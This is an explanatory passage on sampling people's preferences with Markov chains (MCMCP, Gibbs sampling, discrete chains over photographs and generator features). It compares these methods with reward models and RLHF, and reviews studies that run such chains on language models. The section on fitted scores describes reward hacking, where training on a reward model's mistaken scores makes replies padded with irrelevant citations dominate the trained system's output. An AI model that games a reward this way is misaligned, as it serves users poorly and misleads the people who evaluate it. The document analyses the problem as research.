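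This correction works well if the gatekeeper and the person roughly agree. Suppose a person finds two kinds of sad face equally good, but the gatekeeper proposes one kind 99% of the time. In 1,000 samples, only about ten will show the other kind. The correction gives each of these ten samples 99 times as much weight as each of the others, so the estimate depends almost entirely on them.

Yan and colleagues estimated each person's prior over seven facial expressions, including a neutral one, meaning how strongly the person expects to see each. Participants alternated between choosing which of two faces better showed an expression and choosing which of two expressions better described the chosen face. The expressions a person chose, after correction for the gatekeeper's proposals, gave the estimate. The 55 participants each answered 1,000 questions. The whole experiment took each person about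 an hour and a half, which cost £13.50 per person at £9 an hour.

The researchers then tested these priors on 65 photographs that were ambiguous to the network. The network alone predicted 24% of people's answers, compared with 14% for guessing. Multiplying its probabilities by each person's prior raised this to 37% and improved the predictions for 49 of the 55 people. Accuracy on ordinary labelled photographs didn't noticeably fall.

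This is some of the best evidence that a chain can learn something useful about one person in a single session. *Quickly recovering comprehensive individual mental representations of facial affect* (2024) had described ordinary MCMCP as too slow for individuals. But the "priors" may partly reflect answering habits. Someone who tends to choose the word "neutral" would do so in both the chain and the test, whatever they expect faces to show. Yan and colleagues tested only seven expressions, but they suggest that explicit models of individuals could also help personalise language models.

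Showing more than two options per question would also provide more information, but Sanborn and colleagues point out that the usual choice rule doesn't seem to fit people's behaviour as well when there are more options. A slider relies on the same rule with many options, which is one more reason to check slider results against independent ratings.

### Moving through a collection of photographs

A program can lengthen a stick figure's neck by changing a number, but it can't vary a photograph this way. Hsu and colleagues' *discrete MCMCP* instead moves between existing items. The researcher calculates the similarity of every pair of items, links each item to a few similar ones, and uses one of those neighbours as the proposal.

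Each item should have the same number of links, because the chain otherwise oversamples items with more links. If every photograph were linked to the ones most like it, an ordinary face might have 20 links and an unusual one five. A chain at the ordinary face would propose the unusual one with probability 1/20, while the reverse proposal would have probability 1/5. Even if people liked both equally, the ordinary face would get four times as many samples. Hsu and colleagues therefore searched for the network that joined the most similar items while giving each item the same number of links. An exact solution would have taken too long to compute, so they used an approximation that left small differences in the number of links.

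The similarity measure can be crude because it affects how quickly the chain moves but not the distribution it settles into, as long as the chain can reach every item. For the faces, the researchers compared the photographs using 50 numbers computed from their visual features. With six links per photograph, 55 of the 1,271 photographs were cut off from the main network, so the researchers left them out. With 16 links, all 1,271 were connected.

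For happy faces, the real photographs scored about 1.2 to 1.6 points higher on the nine-point rating scale than the computer-generated faces from the earlier chains. For sad faces, the six-link version with real photographs scored slightly higher than the earlier chains, and the 16-link version scored slightly lower.

Hsu and colleagues also ran chains on 4,000 pictures of the seasons, with three chains of 1,000 choices for each season. They compared the chains by counting how often each of 11 basic colours appeared in the chosen pictures. Chains for the same season became more alike as they continued, and the most popular pictures clearly fitted the season. This was a fairly easy test. The researchers had found the pictures by searching for phrases such as "winter season", so a large share were likely to fit each season.

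There were also fewer choices per season than pictures, which was enough to estimate the typical colours of autumn but not the weight of each autumn picture. Similarly, with thousands of possible replies, a researcher could learn that people prefer shorter ones, but participants would never see most of the replies.

### Sampling from what a network has learned

An image generator can produce new pictures instead of relying on a collection. It makes each picture from a list of numbers much shorter than the list of pixels. Changing those numbers can change what the picture shows, while random changes to the pixels of a photograph just make it grainy. Peterson, Suchow and colleagues ran MCMCP on such lists of numbers in *Capturing human category representations by sampling in deep feature spaces* (2018).

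The researchers started with faces, using 3,200 choices by 50 people for four categories: male, female, happy and sad. For comparison, another 50 people chose between pairs of unrelated random faces. A separate group of 30 people strongly preferred the average faces from the chains, even after the researchers doubled the number of choices between random faces.

The main experiment used ten categories, including bottles, birds, people and landscapes, and a generator trained on 1.2 million photographs. The 650 participants each made 64 choices in about five minutes, for a total of 41,600 choices and about 54 hours. At $9 an hour, that would cost about $490. Small changes made up 60% of the proposals and large ones 40%, so that the chain could both refine a picture and move to a different kind of picture.

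People accepted about half of the proposals, which Peterson and colleagues consider a good rate. But people would also accept about half if they were guessing because they couldn't tell which of two blurry pictures looked more like a bottle. They can't have been guessing throughout, because chains for the same category ended up in similar regions, mostly apart from chains for other categories.

The researchers then used the samples to classify about 500 real photographs per category. Each test had five categories, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. Assigning each photograph to the category with the nearest average was right 42% of the time for one set of categories and 37% for the other. Choices between random pictures gave 26% and 30%. Accuracy varied widely between categories, and the nearest-average method recognised 77% of the people but only 1% of the fish. As with the stick-figure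 animals, good typical examples were a weak guide to classifying everything else.

Most generators have too many dimensions to give each one a slider. Keeping only the first ten principal components, as in the StyleGAN experiment, makes a round of sliders manageable, but one slider may still change several features at once. To address this, Yan and colleagues trained a generator to combine the expression from one photograph with the identity from another, penalising it during training if the new face lost either one. They then compressed the expression into 16 numbers, so a chain could change a person's expression while preserving their identity.

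### What are the dimensions of a reply?

To run a chain on replies, somebody has to decide what counts as a small change. For colours, a small change in the numbers makes a small difference to what people see. But adding one word to a reply can reverse its meaning, as in "You should stop taking this medicine" and "You should not stop taking this medicine", and two replies with hardly any words in common can give the same advice.

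One approach is to list attributes. For the biopsy report, a researcher might vary whether the reply names the cancer, gives survival figures, uses medical terms or asks how much the user wants to know. Ten yes-or-no attributes give 1,024 combinations, and twenty give about a million. The sleep study showed that people can make choices of this kind, but its 4,176 choices covered at most one in 50,000 of the possible accounts. That was enough to estimate each attribute's separate effect. Estimating how attributes interact takes more data, and 17 attributes form 136 pairs.

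If nobody thought to list whether the reply mentions that the cancer may come back, the samples can't show that people care about it.

Even the scale of an attribute affects the samples. Suppose people don't care how long a reply is, and a slider runs from 50 to 850 words. About 6% of the samples will be under 100 words if equal distances on the slider add the same number of words, and about 24% will be if equal distances multiply the length by the same factor. A researcher could mistake either figure for a preference. For colours, people can at least check whether the steps along a slider look even, but a scale of honesty or respect for autonomy has no similar check.

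Editing drafts avoids the need for a list. Each participant could improve one sentence of a reply and pass it on, much as each person in a GSP chain changes one dimension. Meylan and colleagues' game of telephone also passed sentences between people, but those participants were trying to repeat the sentences rather than improve them. For an editing chain to sample in the right proportions, a participant would have to consider every possible sentence, or at least the good ones, but most would write one of the first few that came to mind.

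A researcher could instead treat each edit as a proposal and ask someone else to choose between the old version and the new one. But an edit and its reverse aren't equally likely. Suppose people like a reply equally with and without a warning to see a doctor, and editors are three times as likely to add a missing warning as to delete an existing one. The warning will then appear in 75% of the samples, although nobody prefers it. Correcting this would require knowing how likely each edit was, which is very hard to estimate for free text. Edits written by a language model can be biased in the same way.

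Learned features are the most ambitious option. They require a model that turns a list of numbers into a fluent reply, where small changes in the numbers make small changes in meaning. Small errors matter less in pictures than in text. A happy face with a slightly wrong ear still looks happy, but a good medical reply becomes dangerous if the dose changes from 10 to 100 milligrams.

The directions along which replies vary most may also be the wrong ones for participants to adjust. Medical replies could well differ mainly in topic, length and tone, while leaving out a serious risk changes only a sentence. With sliders for the ten largest sources of variation, participants might be able to adjust the tone precisely but have no way to restore the missing warning. Yan and colleagues' separation of expression from identity suggests a more modest use. If a model could vary a reply's tone while keeping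 its medical content fixed, people could sample the tone and leave the content to doctors.

An AI system's conduct is harder to represent as points in a space than its replies are. Whether an assistant asks permission often enough depends on what it does in many situations, so a participant would have to see examples from several situations to compare two ways of behaving. If each way of behaving needed ten examples and each example took two minutes to read, a single choice would take 40 minutes and cost $6. At 60 choices per independent sample, each sample would cost $360.

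Comparing short written principles would take much less effort, and a chain could run on a collection of them just as it ran on 160 words about morality. But two people may both choose "be honest without being cruel" and still disagree about whether the reply to the biopsy report should include the survival figures.

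## How does sampling compare with fitting a reward model?

MCMCP and reward modelling can use the same question about two items, but they differ in which pairs people see. In an MCMCP chain, each pair includes the winner of the previous choice, whereas a developer collecting data for a reward model can show any two replies to anyone at any time. Under the right conditions, the two methods still lead to the same distribution of replies.

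### Two routes to the same replies

Suppose an AI system, the reference model, answers the question about the biopsy report with the cautious reply 70% of the time, the solemn one 20% and the plain one 10%. People's weights for the three replies are 1, 2 and 4, so they choose the plain reply over the cautious one 80% of the time.

In a chain for this prompt, the reference model can propose replies independently of the current one. Let μ(y) be the probability that the reference model writes reply y, and w(y) the weight that people give it. As with the gatekeeper that proposed faces, the chain then samples replies in proportion to μ(y) × w(y), which equals μ(y)e^(r(y)) if the score r(y) is the logarithm of the weight. Here the products are 0.7 × 1, 0.2 × 2 and 0.1 × 4, which add up to 1.5, so the chain spends 47% of its time at the cautious reply and 27% at each of the others. If it starts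 at the cautious reply, it comes within one percentage point of these shares after ten comparisons.

RLHF starts from the same reference model but looks for the distribution p that makes

Σ p(y) r(y) − β Σ p(y) log(p(y)/μ(y))

as large as possible. The first sum is the average score. The other is the *KL divergence*, which measures how far p has moved from the reference model, and β is the weight of this penalty. To find the best p, let q(y) = μ(y)e^(r(y)/β)/Z, where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Replacing r(y) with β(log q(y) − log μ(y) + log Z) turns the whole expression into

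β log Z − β Σ p(y) log(p(y)/q(y)).

Only the last sum depends on p. It is never negative, and it is zero only when p equals q, so q is the best distribution. With β = 1, q is proportional to μ(y)e^(r(y)), which is the distribution the chain samples from without anyone fitting a score.

Using the reference model for proposals also removes the need to define a small change to a reply, because the chain only needs a system that can write complete answers. But people can't choose a good reply until the model proposes one. If the reference model mentions the risk of recurrence in one answer out of a thousand, people will see about a thousand proposals before they find one that mentions it.

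### How far should the replies move?

Developers can choose β, and a smaller value moves the system further from its old habits. The table shows the best distribution for several values. The last column gives the *win rate*, which is how often people would choose a reply from that distribution over one from the reference model:

| | Cautious | Solemn | Plain | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 70% | 20% | 10% | 50% |
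| β = 1, or a chain | 47% | 27% | 27% | 56% |
| β = 0.5 | 23% | 26% | 52% | 64% |
| β = 0.1 | under 0.1% | 0.2% | 99.8% | 74% |

So even a chain that works perfectly would improve the replies only slightly. It would still produce the cautious reply almost half the time, although people prefer the plain one four times out of five.

A researcher could move the chain further by accepting a proposal only if it wins k separate comparisons in a row. The chance of moving from x to y then contains the factor w(y)^k instead of w(y), and the samples follow μ(x)w(x)^k, which matches β = 1/k. This quickly becomes slow as k grows. To match β = 0.1, a proposal would have to win ten times in a row, and one exactly as good as the current reply would be accepted about once in 1,024 attempts. With a reward model, changing β takes no further human judgements.

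Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, prove that only a form of win rate evaluates a system in a way that respects both people's preferences and how common the replies are in the data. By that standard, the bottom row of the table is the best. A researcher who wants to know how opinion is spread would choose another row, because the bottom one leaves out almost everyone who wants caution. Still, sending replies at random in proportion to their support would serve a divided public poorly, because someone who wants the plain reply would get a different one 73% of the time.

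A developer could also train a system to imitate the replies that people chose. The winners of ordinary comparisons between two reference replies would be 61% cautious, 24% solemn and 15% plain, so the chain's samples are better examples to imitate. A reply has to keep winning in a chain, whereas ordinary comparisons are often between two cautious replies. Zhang and Ranganath prove that training on preferred replies lacks some theoretical advantages of RLHF and other win-rate optimisation methods. They also find that win-rate optimisation falls short of its theoretical performance in practice, because the optimum is hard to find, so imitation may not do much worse.

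*Score-Based Density Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) recovers a whole distribution of beliefs from ordinary comparisons, without a chain. At every point, the log density of the winning options rises most steeply in the same direction as the log density of the beliefs, but the rates differ by a factor that depends on the point. A program can therefore learn the distribution of the winners and correct for that factor to recover the beliefs. If this works well with people, a researcher who wants the full spread of opinion won't need to wait for each answer before asking the next question.

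### One prompt or many

Researchers can't learn how to answer a question on tax law from the chain for the biopsy report. With 10,000 comparisons, they could run ten chains of 1,000 choices each and learn a fair amount about ten prompts. They could instead collect one comparison for each of 10,000 prompts and fit a reward model that scores replies to any prompt. This is the most important difference between the two methods for a system that millions of people ask all kinds of questions.

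But a reward model's scores for new prompts contain errors. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them all on comparisons from one of the four, UltraFeedback. The model trained on UltraFeedback ordered 82% of the test pairs correctly, compared with 78% for the model trained on SHP, and 74% and 75% for those trained on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, which concentrate on safety. Another reward model supplied the correct answers, so these figures measure agreement with that model rather than with people. They still show how much accuracy can drop when the training comparisons cover different subjects from the test.

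Training an AI system on a reward model's scores can make rare errors common. Suppose the reference model fills one reply in a thousand with irrelevant citations. People give such replies a weight of 0.5, but the reward model mistakenly gives them 1,000. At β = 1, these replies would make up 40% of the trained system's output, and at β = 0.5 more than 99%. A chain would visit them about 0.03% of the time, because a person would judge them whenever they came up. Pukdee and colleagues note that this problem, known as reward hacking, remains a challenge.

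A chain protects against a reward model's mistakes but not against people's. Participants who were impressed by the citations would choose those replies too. The protection also ends when a developer uses the samples to train a system for other prompts, because that system has to predict what people would have chosen. Imitating samples is still less risky than maximising a score, because the training doesn't search for replies whose scores are too high.

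### What the comparisons can recover

Both methods need weights that explain people's choices. The Bradley–Terry model and many of its extensions assume that all the items fit into a single overall ranking. Lee and Chen (2026) call this a relatively strong assumption in *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity*.

According to Pukdee and colleagues, the model is exactly right if one source produces the winning replies and another independently produces the losing ones. A reply's score is then the logarithm of the ratio between how often the first source produces it and how often the second does. When someone makes the better reply by editing the worse one, the winner depends on the loser, so the model may be wrong. The same problem could arise in chains where participants improve each other's drafts.

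When no scores fit people's choices, the usual training finds the scores whose predictions come closest, giving more weight to pairs that people compared more often. More data doesn't remove the remaining error. In a simulation with 131,072 comparisons, the predicted probabilities were off by 2.8 percentage points on average when the Bradley–Terry model was correct and by 6.6 when it wasn't.

The choice of pairs can even create a ranking where none exists. In the earlier circle, people choose plain over soothing, soothing over cautious, and cautious over plain, each 80% of the time. If a developer asks about plain and soothing ten times as often as about each of the other pairs, the fitted scores put plain at the top, cautious in the middle and soothing at the bottom. These scores imply that people choose plain over cautious 64% of the time, but the true figure is 20%. Okahara, Nakagawa and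 Sugasawa (2026) warn about this kind of bias in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory*. It arises because a single score per item mixes any real ranking with the effects of the circle.

A chain can be just as misleading here, because its proposals can produce what looks like a preference. If it proposed the switch between plain and soothing ten times as often as the other switches, it would spend 46% of its time at plain, 39% at cautious and 15% at soothing.

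### A chain that keeps the circles

Koriyama and Liang designed their Markov chain over a model's replies so that it can use such circles. They start from a function U(x, y) that measures how strongly people prefer reply y to the current reply x. The probability that y is the next reply is proportional to μ(y)e^(U(x, y)). Each step therefore selects from all possible replies at once, more like a slider than a choice between two.

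If scores explain the preferences, so that U(x, y) = r(y) − r(x), the current reply's score cancels out. The next reply is then drawn with probability proportional to μ(y)e^(r(y)), whatever the current one is, and the chain reaches the RLHF optimum in one step. With the 80% circle and a reference model that writes all three replies equally often, the current reply matters. If U is the logarithm of the odds, the chain moves from plain to cautious 76% of the time, stays at plain 19% of the time and moves to soothing 5% of the time. In the long run it still spends a third of its time at each reply, the same split the fitted scores would give.

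The circle is useful when a user wants a better reply than the one on the screen. Koriyama and Liang give an example with three annotators and three outputs, where most annotators prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. An annotator who keeps requesting random outputs needs three on average to get their favourite. If the system instead always moves to the output that most annotators prefer to the current one, the average falls to two. This method uses the fact that the annotator has just rejected the current output, which can't be done with equal scores for all three outputs.

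Koriyama and Liang prove that when preferences are only weakly circular, one step of their chain gives nearly the same result as RLHF that scores each reply by its average preference. The next step adds the main correction for circularity, and later steps change little. Needing few steps would matter for large models, since each step could be expensive. They also prove that the chain's results closely match those of *Nash learning from human feedback*, which looks for the mix of replies that does best against the strongest opposing mix.

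These results are theoretical, apart from a numerical check on 20 imaginary outputs that involved no human judges. Koriyama and Liang leave the practical implementation for later. A program would have to learn U from people's comparisons, and its errors would also affect the chain, a problem that a chain of real choices avoids.

### Fitted scores can speed up a chain

A researcher who runs a chain never knows for certain when it has reached its stationary distribution. *Perfect Sampling from Pairwise Comparisons* (Fotakis, Kalavasis and Tzamos) removes this uncertainty for a finite list of items. It starts with a chain in which somebody else picks the pairs at random. Whenever a pair includes the current item, the winner becomes the current item. If people choose by the Bradley–Terry model, the stationary distribution matches the items' weights in that model.

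They use a technique called coupling from the past to get a sample that doesn't depend on the starting item. The program simulates one copy of the chain from every item and applies the same comparisons to all the copies. Once two copies meet, they stay together. If the comparisons bring all the copies to a single item, the starting item no longer matters. Stopping as soon as they merge would favour some items, so the program fixes the end time and adds earlier comparisons until all the copies are at the same item at that time. This gives an exact sample without having to guess how long the burn-in should be.

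A chain can take a very long time to move between good items that are separated by poor ones. Fotakis and colleagues give the example of seven items in a row with weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16, 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2, where people only compare neighbours. If the neighbouring pairs are chosen at random, a chain needs about 460 comparisons on average to get from one end to the other. With thirteen items and weights that keep halving towards the middle, it needs about 9,000.

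Fotakis and colleagues keep the chain from getting stuck at good items by fitting a weight to each item first. Suppose two items have fitted weights of 4 and 1, so the better one should win 80% of the time. The program ignores a random three quarters of the better item's wins. Each item then replaces the other in 20% of comparisons, so the chain moves almost evenly over the whole list. To restore the preference for good items, the program keeps each sample with a probability proportional to its fitted weight and otherwise tries again.

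Errors in the fitted scores cancel. If the true weights are D and the fitted ones are F, the altered chain samples in proportion to D/F, and keeping each sample with probability proportional to F gives D again. Bad scores make the procedure slower, but the samples are still exact. Fotakis and colleagues prove an upper limit on the average number of comparisons. For n items, this limit grows roughly as n³ when every pair is equally likely to come up. When people only compare neighbours, as in the row of items, it grows faster than that, but no longer exponentially.

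This is also pure theory. It requires fresh, independent answers that follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, and covering all the replies a language model could write would take far too many comparisons. But the division of labour seems promising. A reward model could steer the chain towards replies that people will probably like, while people's choices correct the reward model's mistakes. The gatekeeper for faces already worked in a similar way with real participants.

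### Choosing more informative questions

Fitting a reward model lets researchers choose whichever questions would be most informative. Sampling gives them little choice, because a chain's proposals must follow fixed probabilities for the flows between states to balance. Participants therefore keep getting questions even when their answers are nearly certain.

For the three replies to the biopsy report, counting the chain's samples takes more human judgments than fitting weights. To estimate the share of the plain reply with a standard error of three percentage points, the chain needs about 1,300 steps. People would have to judge about 800 of them, since in the rest the proposal is the same as the current reply. If a researcher instead splits the questions evenly between the three pairs, fits the weights and multiplies them by the reference probabilities, about 350 comparisons are enough.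 The researcher could also fit the weights to the choices made in the chain. Counting samples therefore wastes information when there are only a few items. It makes more sense when almost every reply is new and nobody has a trustworthy model for scoring replies that people haven't compared.

*Active* methods choose each question based on the answers so far. Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, estimated the uncertainty in a reward model's scores. For each prompt, their program picked a reply that might well be the best, then paired it with either another strong reply or one where the result of the comparison was especially uncertain.

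They tested this on a very small language model with 70 million parameters. After 1,400 comparisons, the best version of the active method predicted 59.7% of preferences correctly, compared with 56.1% for randomly chosen pairs. After 3,500 comparisons, the figures were 63.5% and 54.9%. Guessing would give 50%. The larger experiment ran only once, and its random baseline did worse than the one with less data, so part of the difference is probably chance. The results suggest that choosing questions well can help, but another reward model made all the choices in place of people, so they provide little evidence of how people would cope with a long series of difficult comparisons.

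### Forty comparisons about heart transplants

A study with real participants better shows what a few comparisons can achieve. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) asked people what a system for allocating donor hearts should accomplish. Each question showed two sets of results for the whole system, each described by six numbers: years of life gained per donor, survival on the waiting list, the share of patients who get a transplant within a year, the transplant rates of two disadvantaged groups, and the distance hearts travel. Participants chose one set or answered "too close to call".

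Such questions can reveal priorities that comparisons between individual patients can't, such as giving disadvantaged groups a fair chance overall. This partly answers Flanigan and Si's objection that some priorities concern a whole decision rule rather than any single case.

The researchers assumed that each person's utility is a weighted sum of the six numbers. If someone prefers A to B, that answer rules out any weights that would make B better, with a margin for mistakes. The program chose questions to rule out as many of the remaining weights as possible, then switched to another procedure that is certain to finish.

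The 26 participants needed 39.8 comparisons on average (range 17 to 74). A sampling chain of 40 choices would barely have got past its burn-in. Each participant then answered ten new, randomly chosen questions, and the fitted weights predicted 75.8% of the answers, or 80.0% when questions that were too close to call were excluded.

On average, years of life gained received a weight of 0.37 and survival on the waiting list 0.28, while the other four each got 0.12 or less. The researchers trained an allocation policy to maximise the average utility and tested it in a simulation based on real data from 2019. It achieved 95% of what a planner with perfect foresight could have, compared with 66% for the current US policy.

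Assuming a weighted sum makes this efficiency possible. Zilberstein and colleagues prove that if utilities can take any form in which more is always better, finding the best outcome for just two people may require information that grows exponentially with the number of objectives. A weighted sum rules out, for example, the view that extra years of life matter less once survival on the waiting list falls below some minimum. A chain doesn't need to exclude this view in advance, but that flexibility requires many more answers.

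The range of outcomes also has to be limited. If participants could increase years of life and transplant rates without limit, a chain would drift towards the maximum of everything, and researchers would learn nothing about trade-offs. Zilberstein and colleagues avoided this by converting the six numbers to a common scale and requiring their squares to add up to 1, so that more of one meant less of another. Under this rule, a person's favourite outcome has numbers in the same proportions as their weights, so a chain with the same restriction would gather around those weights. It could also show more than one cluster if a weighted sum were the wrong model.

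The participants came from academic communities, and the analysis left out people who quit, which they did after about eight questions on average. The weights therefore don't represent patients or the public. They also varied a lot between participants. The weight on waiting-list survival, for example, averaged 0.28 with a standard deviation of 0.20, so the policy may suit the average much better than it suits many individuals.

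### Training an agent on people's samples

A developer may hope that an AI system trained on people's samples will learn the way of thinking behind them. Kumar, Correa and colleagues (2022) tested this with samples from a chain in *Using natural language and program abstractions to instill human inductive biases*. They studied what people expect of simple patterns, not what people value.

The patterns were four-by-four boards of tiles, each tile red or white, so there were 65,536 possible boards. In each trial of the chain, a participant saw a board with one tile covered and had to say which colour that tile should be if a very simple rule had generated the board. The next participant saw the result with a different tile covered. This is Gibbs sampling with two options per dimension instead of a slider. The researchers kept the 500 boards that came up most often.

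They also made a set of control boards. They trained a neural network on the human boards to predict a covered tile from the other 15, until it was right more than 99% of the time. Then they ran the same kind of chain with the network in place of people. The control boards had statistics similar to those of the human boards, such as the number of red tiles, but no person had chosen them.

An AI agent then learned a game in which it uncovered tiles one at a time. It gained points for red tiles and lost points for white ones, so it did better if it could guess the pattern early. Although the agent trained only on human boards, it did significantly better on new control boards than on new human ones. People did better on the human boards. The agent had learned something from the samples that helped it win, but not the regularities that people use.

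Kumar and colleagues got closer to human behaviour by giving the agent an extra task during training. Between nine and twelve people had described each board as if for someone who had to redraw it. Agents that also learned to predict a numerical summary of these descriptions behaved more like people than agents that learned from automatically generated lists of the red tiles. Short computer programs that drew the boards had a similar effect, as long as they could reuse common parts of patterns. The samples showed which boards people expect, and the descriptions added information about the concepts people use to make sense of them.

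For an assistant's replies, the counterpart would be to collect people's reasons along with their choices. The transplant study offers a small test of whether reasons help. Thirteen participants explained some of their answers, and the researchers gave several language models these explanations and the participants' earlier choices. The best model predicted 79.2% of the new answers, compared with 82.3% for the simple weighted sums. Because participants saw six clearly labelled numbers on the screen, their reasons may have added little to what their choices already showed. Replies in ordinary language have no such numbers, so reasons might be more useful there.

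## Can language models take part in the chains?

Chains are slow and expensive because they have to wait for people, whereas a language model can answer thousands of questions quickly. Researchers could run a chain on a model to study the model itself, have a model write proposals for people to judge, or use a model's answers in place of people's. Only the last use requires the model to answer as people would.

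### GPT-4 and the colour of a lemon

An early example, *Probing BERT's priors with serial reproduction chains* (2022), adapted the game of telephone to a model that fills in missing words. *Recovering Mental Representations from Large Language Models with Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (Zhu, Yan and Griffiths, 2024) tried four methods on GPT-4, then a leading model. It used six words from Harrison and colleagues' colour experiment and described each colour by three numbers. In direct prompting, GPT-4 wrote a colour code for the word. In direct sampling, it said whether randomly chosen codes matched the word. In MCMC, it chose between two codes, and in Gibbs sampling, it filled in one missing number. Each method ran for 500 steps, and the researchers repeated the last three methods four times.

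The Gibbs chains usually settled within about ten steps, while the MCMC chains took much longer. To compare GPT-4 with people, the researchers divided the colour space into 1,800 boxes and calculated a distance that is 0 if both put the same share of samples in every box, and 1 if they have no box in common. The distance was at least 0.80 for every method and every word. MCMC came closest to people for chocolate, lemon, grass and lavender, but its distances were still 0.81 for lavender, 0.95 for lemon and 0.98 for grass.

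The comparison was harsh because the human samples came from aggregated chains, which lose most of people's natural variety, and 500 samples leave most of 1,800 boxes empty anyway. People also saw real colours, while GPT-4 had only number codes. The study shows that chains can run on a model and that they beat direct questions on most words, but we can learn little from it about how similar GPT-4's idea of a lemon is to ours.

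In *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) gave GPT-4 the questions about lifespans, films and pharaohs that Lewandowsky and colleagues had asked people. They ran 100 chains of 12 steps for each quantity. GPT-4's most common answers matched people's, although the researchers had to judge this by eye from published graphs. The distributions for pharaohs' reigns differed because people overestimate their length and GPT-4 was more accurate. In a later version of the paper, Zhu and Griffiths add that GPT-4's priors often vary less than people's.

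They also checked whether a prior from the chains could predict GPT-4's other answers. After running chains about how strongly a protein affects a gene, they asked GPT-4 new questions of the same kind. When the protein promoted the gene, the chains' prior improved predictions only slightly. Its predictions correlated with GPT-4's answers at 0.86, compared with 0.85 for a prior that treated all strengths as equally likely. The prior helped more when the protein suppressed the gene, where the correlations were 0.79 and 0.72.

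Researchers have since used chains of models to study how text drifts, how cooperation evolves and how invented languages spread, according to *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026).

### Models that repeat what they see

In another task, Zhu and Griffiths gave GPT-4 the results of ten coin flips and asked it to predict the number of heads in 100 more. The program set the coin's bias to the predicted proportion of heads, simulated ten new flips and prompted GPT-4 again. Most chains ended near 0% or 100% heads, as they would if GPT-4's prior favored completely biased coins.

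Cui and Yu (2025) offer a simpler explanation in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*. Suppose a model always multiplies the number of heads in ten flips by ten to estimate the percent chance of heads. If it sees three heads, it answers 30%. The next ten flips then contain three heads on average, but they may contain two or five, which changes the model's next answer. The number of heads keeps changing at random until it reaches 0 or 10, where it stays, because a coin with a 0% or 100% chance of heads always lands the same way. On average, the number neither rises nor falls from one round to the next, so a chain that starts with three heads has a 30% chance of ending at ten.

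This happens quickly. If all the chains start with a fair coin, the standard deviation of the answers is already 0.42 after 12 steps. It would be 0.5 if every chain had reached one of the extremes. Zhu and Griffiths' chains also had 12 steps, so a model following this rule could produce their result without having any belief about coins.

The proof that such chains converge to the prior assumes that each learner draws an answer at random from the posterior. A model that always multiplies by ten doesn't sample this way, so the long-run distribution reflects the random flips and the starting point. Researchers usually set a model's *temperature*, which controls how random its output is, to 1 so that the model draws each word with the probability it has learned. This doesn't help if the model has learned to give one answer a probability of nearly 100%.

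Cui and Yu's test is to start the chains at different values. A chain that samples from the posterior forgets where it started, so if the final distribution depends on the starting value, it isn't the prior. They tried this with six models:

| Model | Did the starting value matter? | Where the coin chains ended |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Yes | All heads or all tails |
| GPT-4o | No | Almost always all heads |
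| Gemma 2 2B | No | Mostly all tails |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku | No | Around half heads |
| Llama 3.1 70B | No | Mostly few heads |

The test can reveal that a chain has failed, but passing it doesn't confirm that the chain has found the right distribution. GPT-4o passed with misleading results. It avoided predicting zero heads, so its chains could get stuck only at all heads, and Cui and Yu don't think this reflected a belief that coins always land heads. Griffiths and Kalish's chains of learners who always picked the most probable language also stopped depending on where they started, but they turned a 60% preference into 95%.

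When the question was about life expectancy, the starting values eventually stopped affecting the answers in all six models' chains. The same model can therefore answer one question almost deterministically and another more randomly, so researchers need to repeat the test for each new question.

### Answers that fit no single distribution

Gibbs sampling also assumes that all of a model's answers come from one underlying distribution. Suppose a model alternates between revising the tone and the length of a reply. When it revises tone, it makes 90% of long replies warm and 90% of short ones cold, but when it revises length, it makes 90% of warm replies short and 90% of cold ones long. Right after a change of tone, 90% of replies are either long and warm or short and cold, but right after a change of length, only 10% are, so no single distribution of replies is consistent with both kinds of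 revision.

Choi, Gouk and Whitammer (2026) point out in *Structured Inference with Large Language Gibbs* that such a chain still settles on a compromise between the model's response tendencies if the program picks the next feature at random and every answer is possible. In the example, each combination of tone and length would make up a quarter of the samples, which would look like no preference among the combinations.

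The compromise can still be useful. Choi and colleagues had models mark 64 proposed answers to maths problems as right or wrong, then repeatedly reconsider each mark in light of the others. Llama 3.1 8B was right 89% of the time, compared with 79% when it went through the list once in random order. For OLMo 3 32B, the figures were 87% and 80%. Neither model had been trained to follow instructions. The version of Llama with that training was biased when asked for random numbers, and Gibbs sampling didn't remove the bias.

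Two-way choices depend on the model having a single set of weights over the options, but Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) found in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* that this is rarely true. They had seven open-weight models, including Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 35B, compare every pair within sets of 50 jokes, 50 people in moral dilemmas, 50 cities and 50 isotopes. Each pair appeared in both orders and with four wordings. If a model has fixed utilities with independent noise and usually picks A over B and B over C, it should pick A over C at least as often as it makes either of those choices. In nearly every test, the models broke this rule far more often than chance could explain. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but also the old woman rather than the athlete.

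Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model contains several consistent rankings and each answer follows one at random. For the moral dilemmas, the effective number of rankings ranged from 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B, compared with 2.6 for human answers. If so, a single model can distort the samples in the same way as two groups of people sharing a chain. Separate chains solve this problem for people, but not for a model that may switch rankings between answers.

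Researchers who have access to a model's probabilities may not need a chain at all. They must ask a person the same question many times to learn that the person picks the plain reply 70% of the time, but they can read this number directly from many models. Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, treat the log odds of each answer as the sum of a fixed prior, the evidence in the prompt and some noise, and estimate the prior from many prompts. In one test, they asked small models how far someone had shifted each letter in a coded message. The messages were random letters, so all 26 shifts were equally plausible, yet each model favoured some shifts, and these differed between models. Estimating the prior this way works well for a short list of answers, but a chain is more useful when the answers are whole replies,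 because there are too many to list.

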